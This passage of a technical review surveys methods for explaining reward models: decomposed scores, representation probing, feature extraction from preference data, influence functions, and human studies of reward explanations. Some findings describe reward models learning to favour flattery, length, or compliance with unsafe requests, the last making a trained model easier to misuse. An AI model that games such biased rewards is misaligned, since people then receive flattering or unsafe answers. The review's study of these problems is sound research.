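Even on the targeted pairs, the helpfulness score wasn't specific to helpfulness. When answers differed mainly in helpfulness, it ranked the more helpful one higher 67% of the time, while four scores with other names did so 71% or 72% of the time. With 200 pairs, that difference could be due to chance. But the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and the audit found that the 19 scores fell into roughly five groups. When two scores are this closely correlated, the gating network can shift weight from one to the other with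 hardly any effect on the total, so a report that an answer won on helpfulness rather than correctness means very little.

### What the internal state contains

The information in a reward model's internal state limits how good a named score computed from it can be. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, measure this information with a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier on its internal state to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

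No reward model did well on everything. On the easy version, one built on Llama 3.1 reached 90.9% for harmlessness but only 71.1% for helpfulness. One built on Gemma did best on correctness, at 74.5%, but reached only 54.5% for harmlessness. On the hard version, the Llama-based model had the highest average in the main comparison, at 67.0%, but its accuracy on correctness was only 51.5%.

The result for FsfairX helps explain the audit, because ArmoRM computes its 19 scores from the same state. On the easy version, the classifier was right about helpfulness only 66.0% of the time. If the state contains little usable information about helpfulness, a helpfulness score computed from it can't be very accurate.

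However, high scores on MRMBench may be misleading. Five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% for complexity. This would happen if about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the classifiers nearly always chose it, in which case the score would be no evidence of what the models represent.

The researchers also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every attribute, the correlation between MRMBench accuracy and the policy's performance was above 0.8. More training data could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that representing an attribute better improves the policy.

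A classifier can also find information that the reward head doesn't use. For example, a state may encode whether an answer is harmful even if harm has no effect on the score. MRMBench can therefore show that information is available to a reward model without showing that it affects the score.

### What still needs explaining

Named parts let a developer see that safety took 2.1 points off an answer about medicines, but not why the safety weight was 0.7 or why the answer scored only 1 for safety. In ArmoRM, a gating network sets the weight, and a network with 8 billion parameters produces the hidden state from which the score is computed. Developers can apply the methods for explaining ordinary reward models to both numbers, but they face the same difficulties. Nadaf, for instance, found that the contributions of ArmoRM's internal components did not predict their causal effects.

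The list of attributes also needs checking, because a preference missing from the list can distort the scores for attributes that are on it. Suppose people favour flattery and the list has no score for it. A concept bottleneck learns from preferences and concept labels together, so training may raise its helpfulness score for flattering answers. The explanation then mistakes the effect of flattery for helpfulness. ArmoRM's frozen scores can't shift in this way, but raters who like being flattered may already have rated flattering answers as more helpful. Letting people choose the attributes could make the list more relevant, but wouldn't prevent this problem.

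Wang, Huo and colleagues compute the reward model's average internal state for each MRMBench label and measure how far a new answer's state is from the nearest average. They suggest that a large distance means the reward depends on something outside the benchmark's six attributes. During reinforcement learning, they discarded answers that were too far from every average. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57% with no discarding and 54% when they discarded the same number at random. The method therefore seems to identify less reliable scores, though it can't be used to tell which attribute is missing.

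*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that splits its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder, then adds them back together before making a prediction. A reward model could break down its scores in the same way. If known concepts accounted for 0.9 points of one response's 1.4-point lead over another, a developer would know that those concepts left more than a third of the lead unexplained.

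None of this checks whether the known concepts have the right names. To check the names, developers could use Reber and colleagues' double rewrites to change one attribute at a time and record all the named scores. If making an answer more flattering raises its helpfulness score as much as making it more useful does, the label is wrong, even if the parts add up exactly.

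## Tracing preferences to the training data

A score labelled "helpfulness" shows a developer how many points an answer earned under that label, but not where the reward model's preference came from. The most obvious source is the preference pairs in the training data, which a developer can study without a trained reward model.

A description of the pairs can show which preferences a reward model could have learned from the labels, but not which ones it did learn. This is because very different reward models, like the earlier length and detail models, can fit the same pairs equally well.

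### What people could choose between, and what they chose

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. A measurable preference is a consistent way in which the two answers in a pair differ. If both answers are always equally formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality. An expressed preference is a difference that also predicts which answer people chose. The method finds both in three steps, without a predefined list of attributes.

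1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. It has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.
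2. **Name them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of compressing data, only about five did.
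3. **Relate them to the choices.** For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from seeming predictive just because answers that have it tend to be longer. The researchers then convert $\beta_j$ into a change in the answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

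| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

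The first two rows conflict. HH-RLHF's labellers preferred refusals of dangerous requests, while users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may train one reward model both to favour and to penalise refusals of similar requests.

The feature names are only approximate. The refusal feature is active in 16% of LMArena's pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature probably also responds to other things.

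The sustainability result shows why a correct description can still mislead. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one pair, the user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. But a reward model could fit these labels by penalising any mention of sustainability, which would be harmful when someone asks how to cut their household's emissions. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices.

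### How much the features account for

To measure how well the features predict human choices, the researchers used AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across five datasets, the features averaged an AUC of 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

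That average covers a range from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, the features reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, while a classifier that used all 1,536 numbers in the embeddings reached 0.647. About 70% of the gap between the features and the reward model therefore comes from information missing from the embeddings, rather than from the reduction to 32 features. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the answer raised the classifier to 0.674, so some of the missing information seems to be about how preferences depend on the prompt.

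The 67% also measures how well the features predict human preferences, not how well they predict the reward model's output. Two predictors can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Replacing the human labels in the third step with labels from the reward model would give a summary of the reward model itself.

Some evidence suggests that the features reflect people's reasons for their choices. Some Community Alignment annotators had written notes explaining why they chose an answer, which the method never used. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the notes matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features. The test was lenient, since a note counted as a match if it mentioned the same attribute as the feature, even if the annotator liked an attribute that the feature's description said was absent.

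Averages across annotators can hide disagreement here too. Community Alignment's labels strongly favour lists over paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

### Testing the description by changing the labels

Movva and colleagues tested the LMArena finding by training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original labels and, separately, on corrected ones. With the original labels, the model chose the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. To correct the labels, they reversed those of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. This raised safety accuracy to 46.2%, while the model's results on other abilities stayed within the margin of error. The labels were therefore a cause of the unsafe preference, although the model trained on the corrected labels still failed more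 than half of the safety tests.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tests many such predictions at once. The researchers used autoencoder features to find what separates chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They then trained a Llama model on Dolci with Direct Preference Optimization and compared its answers before and after. For groups of features measured across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group changed ($R^2=0.9$). For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The researchers had also found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model became easier to misuse. This evidence about reward models is indirect, because Direct Preference Optimization trains the policy without a separate reward model. The prompts also came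 from Dolci, so the predictions might be worse on unfamiliar prompts.

### Which features a reward model takes up

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, start from the reward model's scores instead of the human choices. They compared two versions of a small open reward model. Both had learned from the same three datasets, and the second had also learned from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are what the dataset is supposed to teach. The other 17 include eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimates how many points go with each feature:

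$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in a pair share, such as the prompt. The researchers call $\beta_\tau$ the feature's imprint.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a harmless answer beats a harmful but otherwise equal one rose from 30% to 89%. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF than either set of imprints alone. However, unlike a controlled rewrite, the regression can't separate harmlessness from an unlisted attribute that usually accompanies it.

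After training, the second model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the first model had agreed with the human label and the second did not. A second person would dispute about as many labels as the reward model did, based on the agreement rates that Casper and colleagues cite.

Many of the disputed pairs were also ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither answer in 73% of the dataset. In the rest, they supported the human label in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as people did, but in only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. Revel and colleagues conclude that misalignment with the labels often comes from unclear entries. Some labels may be wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also have learned the same mistaken notion of harmlessness from similar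 pretraining data, a possibility the researchers could not check.

### From a bad result back to individual pairs

The surest way to learn what a pair taught a reward model is to remove it and retrain, but nobody can afford to do that for every pair. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate the result instead:

$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

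The gradient $\nabla\ell(d)$ describes how the loss on pair $d$ changes with the network's weights, $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. A positive value means that counting the pair more heavily in training would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. To look for length bias, the researchers used trusted comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. Human annotators checked 100 pairs that the method had flagged in HH-RLHF and judged 47 of them mislabelled.

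A developer may instead want to know which pairs lie behind one poor answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, use the internal state $\phi$ that reaches the reward head. For each training pair they subtract the loser's state from the winner's. They then collect the pairs whose differences are closest to the poor answer's state, and stop when a weighted average of the differences reproduces it:

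$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y)=\sum_i\omega_i\big[\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big],\qquad \omega_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\omega_i=1$$

Because the reward head is linear, the same weights divide the answer's score among the pairs, apart from any constant. If three pairs have score gaps of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.3. When no weighted average matches exactly, the method uses the closest one.

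In one case, a user wanted to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the policy suggested soft leggings and a loose T-shirt. In one of the pairs the method found, someone had asked for comfortable, casual trousers, and the chosen answer recommended leggings, which was reasonable advice for that request.

The researchers then make the reward model unlearn the pairs by running training in reverse on them, and fine-tune the policy with the altered reward model. They apply the new reward only to prompts that had received poor answers, and penalise the policy for changing its answers to other prompts. The method selected between 836 and 1,073 pairs in each experiment, a little over 2% of the reward model's training data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's win rate against the model it started from rose by 4 to 13 percentage points on new prompts. Without the penalty, the new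 policy beat the old one on 84% to 92% of the prompts whose answers it was meant to improve, but on only 32% to 46% of all the validation prompts.

Liu and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that the explanations are correct. Unlearning the same number of random pairs as a control would make this more convincing, because extra training aimed at weak answers might help whichever pairs the method picked. The matching step is also questionable, because the choice of "closest" pairs depends partly on something that has no effect on any comparison. Whatever the states of all answers share cancels when one state is subtracted from another, but it remains in the state of a single answer.

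*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) offers a stronger test, because it retrains the reward model from the same starting point. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 pairs affects the losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then reweighted the pairs to reduce the model's reliance on style and trained again with five random seeds. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard, where style favours the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy.

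One severe side effect was a drop in accuracy from 96% to 52% on Easy comparisons about sensitive requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. Such pairs teach a reward model to penalize needless refusals, but they also look like examples of length bias because the longer answer is the preferred one.

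### Where the reward model departs from its data

Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, so it ranks that answer first every time. If longer answers are better and hurried labellers sometimes miss this, the reward model has corrected their mistakes. This may explain why ARGO's rubrics did better with a reward model's labels than with users' own choices. If the 60% instead reflects a bias, the reward model has made that bias more consistent. A description of the labels would look the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, and the scores of reward models trained on such data became strongly linked to length.

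Other preferences may not be in the pairs at all, such as the leanings towards "freedom" or "love" that reward models inherit from their starting models. Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed the Dolci pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction. Preference training still increased the behaviour somewhat, and they found many more such examples in data from an earlier training stage.

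The list of measurable preferences could help identify these cases. If the answers in a dataset's pairs never differ in formality, the labels contain no direct evidence about it. A developer could make an answer more formal with a controlled rewrite and score it again. If the score changed, the preference would have to come from the starting model or from what the reward model had learned about a related attribute.

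## What people learn from explanations of a reward

Researchers have tested most of the explanations described so far using models rather than people. They rewrite answers and score them again, or give an explanation to a language model and count its correct predictions. Neither test shows whether an explanation helps a person understand the reward. Most experiments with people come from robotics and games, where the rewards are simple enough for researchers to know exactly what a participant should have learned.

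### Ways to measure understanding

The earlier coding reward adds points for passed tests and subtracts points for length. After someone reads this rule, a researcher could ask them to name the criteria, rank the weights, or pick the higher-scoring of two programs. They may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, someone who can recite the rule may not notice that a shorter program can score higher despite passing fewer tests.

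Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the real one, and tested them on people. A factor analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together, sorted the four measures into two groups. One reflects knowledge of the features and their weights, and the other knowledge of the behaviour that the reward favours.

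Later experiments used one measure from each group. For feature ranking, a participant puts the features in order of importance:

$$FR=\frac{|W_H\cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H\cup W_{GT}|}$$

$W_{GT}$ is the set of true pairwise comparisons, such as "accuracy counts more than brevity", and $W_H$ is the participant's set. If the true order is accuracy, brevity, politeness and the participant swaps the last two, the sets share two comparisons out of four distinct comparisons in total, so the result is 2/4 = 0.5.

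For best demonstration, the participant shows the best behaviour they can think of, such as a route across a map:

$$BD=1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^-)}$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\xi_H$ is the participant's route, and $\xi^*$ and $\xi^-$ are the best and worst possible routes. If the participant's route earns 2 points, the best earns 3 and the worst earns −2, the result is 0.8.

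People can also rank behaviours that someone else has produced. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a person's ranking with the reward's ranking to check whether the reward matches what that person wants. The same comparison could test an explanation if participants ranked new answers by the scores they expected a reward model to give.

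Effort has to be measured separately, and most of these studies do this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand and frustration after a task.

### Criteria or examples

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah distinguish two kinds of information about a reward. An explanation can describe the features and their weights, for example by saying that speed counts twice as much as staying in lane. Or it can show examples of behaviour, such as a car that keeps overtaking. For language reward models, ARGO's rubrics describe features, and lists of high-scoring words are examples of behaviour. With either kind, people have to work out what the criteria imply for a new case, but with examples they have to infer the criteria first.

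In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah then compared a broad range of explanation techniques on people, using rewards with different numbers of features. Participants understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work. Telling people the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload.

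Abstractions were the best alternative to direct information. An abstraction replaces several related features with one broader feature. For example, "manner" might replace politeness, warmth and tact. When the reward was complex, participants who received abstractions reported less work and rated the explanations more favourably.

Direct information did well in these tests partly because a person who has just read the weights can rank them from memory. The finding about abstractions is more useful for reward models, where nobody has a short list of true weights to show people. But Sanneman's thesis, which also varied the number of simultaneous tasks and the number of robots, adds that an abstraction has to suit the domain and the user. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers built the groupings by hand.

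### An explanation as a compressed reward

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate the groupings automatically. They treat an explanation as a compressed version of the reward and look for the one that maximises

$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

$X$ stands for the features, $Y$ for the reward and $Z$ for the groups that the explanation puts the features into. The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits that the groups carry about the reward. The second, complexity, is the number of bits they carry about the features, and $\beta$ sets the price of each bit. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one that penalises a policy for drifting.)

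A map has four equally likely squares, two worth 1 point and two worth −1. The table compares four explanations of these rewards with $\beta=0.2$. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible guess of each square's reward, given the explanation.

| Explanation | Informativeness | Complexity | Value of the formula | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every square | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.6 | 0 |
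| Good squares and bad squares | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8 | 0 |
| Left half and right half, one good square in each | 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.2 | 1 |
| Treats all squares alike | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |

Grouping the squares by reward halves the complexity without reducing accuracy, while grouping them by position is just as complex but useless for predicting the reward. Real rewards rarely repeat exactly, so compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. If the good squares had rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, a reader told only that both were good would guess 0.9 and have a squared error of 0.01 on each.

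This theory is the closest in the literature to a formal version of the third standard from the first section, that an explanation should generalise efficiently. But it covers only the explanation. Experiments are needed to test whether lower distortion makes people understand more and whether extra bits make them work harder.

### What the experiment confirmed

Sanneman and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, participants crossed a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1 point. In the other, they collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. Each task had an irregular reward and a smooth one, in which neighbouring squares or similar shades had similar values.

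The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped the squares or colours by reward. Others deliberately grouped them by something less relevant, such as a square's column or the amount of red in a colour, so that two maps could be equally complex but differ in distortion. After each map, participants ranked features, chose a route and rated their workload. Fifty-one people completed the grid task and 47 completed the colour task. The researchers excluded six people from the grid task and two from the colour task.

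The table shows Spearman correlations, which are 1 or −1 when one quantity always rises or falls with the other.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, irregular | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
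| Colour, irregular | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Less distorted maps were associated with better feature rankings in all four cases. The link between complexity and workload was significant in only one of the four separate tests, but in both tasks once the researchers pooled the two rewards and allowed for differences between participants. In the grid task, fitted workload rises from 80 points for a map with one region to 147 for a map that carries two bits, the equivalent of four equal regions.

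Much of the effort came from sources other than complexity. In the colour task, the line starts at 156 points, so even a colour map with no information was associated with more reported effort than a four-region map of the grid.

The clearest failure was in the colour task, where better maps did not reliably lead to better routes. Some participants with uninformative maps found the best route by luck. The heat map also appeared separately from the grid that people had to cross, so they had to look up each colour's value and apply it to the grid. Similarly, a reader of a reward model's rubric may learn that it favours "concrete deliverables" and still have trouble deciding which of two long answers has more of them.

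The feature-ranking results are better evidence of a trend than of how much people understood. For an undistorted grid map, the fitted line gives a route score of about 1.0, which is perfect, but a ranking score of only 0.35, close to the score of about a third that someone would get by ordering many features at random.

Distortion is also calculated as if the reader made the best possible use of the explanation, and extra detail can never hurt such a reader. Real readers can misapply extra detail, as ARGO's judge seems to have done with the more complicated early rubrics. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that simplifying an explanation beyond some point may also make it harder to interpret, and so increase the workload again.

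### Breaking a reward into parts

Another way to explain a reward is to show how much each part of it contributes to a decision, much as ArmoRM's 19 scores are supposed to do. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this together with examples of behaviour. Their agents estimate the future reward from each possible action separately for each component $c$ and add up the estimates:

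$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $a$ is the action. A bar chart of the separate $Q_c$ values shows what the agent expects to gain from an action. A driving agent might change lanes mainly because it earns points for doing so, or because the other lane lets it speed up.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. Half of the participants saw moments sampled at random from the agent's behaviour, and the others saw decisive moments, where the agent expected a large difference between its options. Within each half, some watched short videos and others saw still images with the bar charts. Participants then compared each pair of components and said which one mattered more to the agent, or that the two mattered equally. After screening, 127 people took part in a study of driving agents and 159 in a study of Pacman agents.

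The bar charts significantly improved people's answers in both studies. Among participants who saw only videos, decisive moments helped in Pacman but not in driving. Adding decisive moments to the bar charts did not significantly improve answers overall in either study.

There were hints that the explanations helped when an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pacman agent valued eating blue ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills. The table shows how often participants got these cases right.

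| Explanation | Driving agent | Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Decisive moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments and bar charts | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments and bar charts | 55% | 31% |

The driving result looks promising but is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for 44% and 55% overlap heavily. In Pacman, even the best group did no better than chance, which was one in three. People who saw only random moments did worse than chance in both cases, which suggests that the videos misled them.

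In the driving study, participants reported about the same confidence and satisfaction with every explanation, although the bar charts clearly improved their answers. In a smaller study with 30 participants, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people preferred explanations in words to decision trees, but made more consecutive mistakes with the explanations in words. A developer who asks colleagues whether a reward model's explanation was helpful may therefore learn little about whether they can use it.

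The Pacman study also shows that knowing the rewards may not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour. An ordinary pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5, and a blue ghost 20 or more. The agent trained with no special weighting nevertheless concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze is full of them. Someone who had memorised the points would probably have predicted the opposite. A reward model that adds a little for confident wording and a lot for something answers rarely contain could mislead readers in the same way.

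### How far this applies to language reward models

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the true features, and there were few of them, either three or four reward components or one map of 25 squares. The same is true of newer work such as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), in which participants teach a simulated robot how to behave around coffee. The explanation names the one feature that the robot's reward leaves unclear, such as how to treat a laptop or a person nearby, and the researchers chose that feature. With a reward model, finding the features is most of the work. Researchers have rated the features of sparse autoencoders, but they tested whether a label fits, not whether it helps anyone predict a score.

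The information bottleneck method also needs the reward for every possible input, which is easy to list for 25 squares and impossible for text. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that approximate versions could work at a larger scale, and name RLHF as a promising use. A developer could apply such a version to a sample of answers labeled for a fixed list of attributes. But the explanation would lose accuracy when the list left out something the reward model responds to, and again when the compression merged attributes. A short explanation could therefore have almost no distortion relative to the list and still miss the main reason for the scores.

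*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closest to testing explanations given in language. Its preference model applies the Bradley–Terry rule to text embeddings to infer what one person likes from their choices. A language model first proposes reasons for choosing each option in a set of pairs, then condenses them into a few named dimensions. For films, one dimension runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional". The system can then put its inferences into words, for example that someone loves emotional films.

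Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. In direct comparisons, participants chose the method's preference profiles over the alternatives and rated its predictions as more accurate. However, they could check the profiles and predictions against what they already knew of their own tastes. Someone reading an explanation of a reward model has no such knowledge. Participants also rated predictions, which is easier than making them.

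The researchers also applied the method to chatbot answers but did not run a human experiment on them. Fifteen named dimensions captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone's preferences, so the figure doesn't measure how much a reader would miss. But it suggests that chatbot answers are harder to describe with a short list than films are.

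There seems to be no published study in which people read an explanation of a language reward model and then predict which of two new answers it will prefer. The closest tests lack either human readers or a reward model. In one, He and colleagues used a language model to check whether an explanation identified the higher-scoring answer, and the answers were the ones the explanation described rather than new ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes human users, but the models explain their own behaviour rather than a reward model's scores.

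The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. One group of participants would predict a reward model's choices unaided, a second would read a rubric first, and a third would spend the same time looking at past comparisons with their winners. The choice of test pairs would matter most. People can often guess a reward model's choice by picking the answer they prefer, so many of the pairs should be ones where its choice differs from most people's. Developers most need the explanation for these pairs, and a reader who merely found it plausible would predict them badly.

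## People and AI designing explanations together

People write readable criteria, but they tend to describe what they would reward, which may differ from what the reward model rewards. Automatic searches start from the reward model's own scores, so they can find preferences that people might not have guessed, but their results are often long or oddly worded, and some have misleading names. In co-design, people and an AI system each propose, test and revise parts of an explanation, with the aim of combining the strengths of both approaches.

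### Three explanations of one reward model

The figures in this table are invented. Readers see two new answers to a prompt and predict which one the reward model scores higher. Without an explanation, they are right 60% of the time. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieves, which is the measure from the first section.

| Explanation | Words | Time per prediction | Readers' accuracy | Share of possible gain |
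|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long, confident answers win" | 4 | 5 seconds | 66% | 15% |
| One-page rubric | 400 | 1 minute | 74% | 35% |
| 2,000 named features with weights | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 64% | 10% |

Suppose a program that applied all 2,000 weights would be right 88% of the time. The feature list would then contain the most information, but people find it so hard to use that they do worse with it than with four words.

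It makes more sense to set a limit, such as 50 words and a minute per prediction, and look for the most accurate explanation within it than to divide the gain by the length. Dividing would rank the four-word rule far above the rubric, at 1.5 percentage points per word against 0.035, even though readers of the rule still get a third of the predictions wrong.

Someone who studied the feature list might find that three sentences summarize hundreds of its entries: "Confident wording raises the score except on medical questions. Lists help in instructions and hurt in personal letters. A refusal scores higher when anything follows it." If those 26 words brought readers to 72%, they would be nearly as useful as the full page. The information bottleneck method makes a similar trade between length and accuracy, but only after someone has listed the features.

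### How the loop would work

A co-design loop for a reward model could have five steps.

1. People and a program build a vocabulary. The program extracts features from the reward model or its data, and people add attributes that matter to them, including rare ones.
2. A language model drafts criteria from pairs of scored answers. People suggest others, and suggest conditions such as "only on medical questions".
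3. The program tests every criterion by rewriting answers and scoring them again. Nobody votes on whether a criterion is true.
4. People merge criteria, cut them and give them clearer names. Each new wording goes back to step 3, and the language model that rewrites the answers sees only the new wording.
5. New readers use the explanation to predict the reward model's choices on new pairs. The loop stops when further changes no longer improve their predictions enough to justify the extra words.

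The last step needs new readers because the people who wrote the explanation know more than it says.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this whole loop on a language reward model. People only read the finished rubric in ARGO, only screened the final candidates in the evolutionary bias search, and only chose the concepts in the concept bottleneck of Laguna and colleagues. People do more in other methods, where they reject explanations, name the features that matter, learn from examples, or edit the criteria.

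### Rejecting an explanation

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a method in which a person checks a learned reward by judging its explanations. In one example, a self-driving car learns from drives in which dogs always appear with their owners. These drives fit a reward for stopping for people or dogs just as well as a reward for stopping for people with dogs. A car that learned the second reward might not stop for a dog on its own.

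The tester asks the system to explain its reward in a situation from the training data, such as a person walking two dogs. The system reports the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. If dogs contribute very little, the tester can see the problem without putting the car in front of a lone dog. The tester rejects the explanation, and the system shows how another reward that also fits the data would explain the same situation. The tester then picks the better explanation.

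The system uses this choice to update its beliefs about the reward:

$$P(R\mid D,C)\;\propto\;P(C\mid R)\,P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

$R$ is a candidate reward, $D$ is a set of ranked pairs of drives, and $C$ is the feedback on explanations. $P(D\mid R)$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the total reward of each drive as its score. For simple weighted-sum rewards, $P(C\mid R)$ is zero unless the candidate's own explanation $e_R$ is closer to the chosen explanation $e^+$ than to the rejected one $e^-$ in every comparison:

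$$d(e^+,e_R)<d(e^-,e_R)$$

Suppose an explanation lists the weights on people and dogs, and the tester prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0). A candidate with weights (1, 0.8) is 0.2 away from the chosen explanation and 0.8 away from the rejected one, so it remains under consideration. A candidate with weights (1, 0.3) is closer to the rejected explanation, so its probability drops to zero. The loop continues until an explanation passes every test. In an earlier version, *REVEALE* (2023), the tester can also decline to answer.

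If the system compares random explanations of a weighted-sum reward, each answer halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven answers would remove about 99% of them. Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not be random. In their experiments, reaching the best accuracy took 64 comparisons with weighted sums and 256 with neural networks.

They tested the method on five small simulated tasks in which the training data left the reward ambiguous. The table shows the average reward that the resulting policies earned in new environments. The two middle columns use different explanations. Gradients show the direction and size of the reward's change with each feature, while saliency maps show only the size.

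| Task | Ranked paths only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Policy using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
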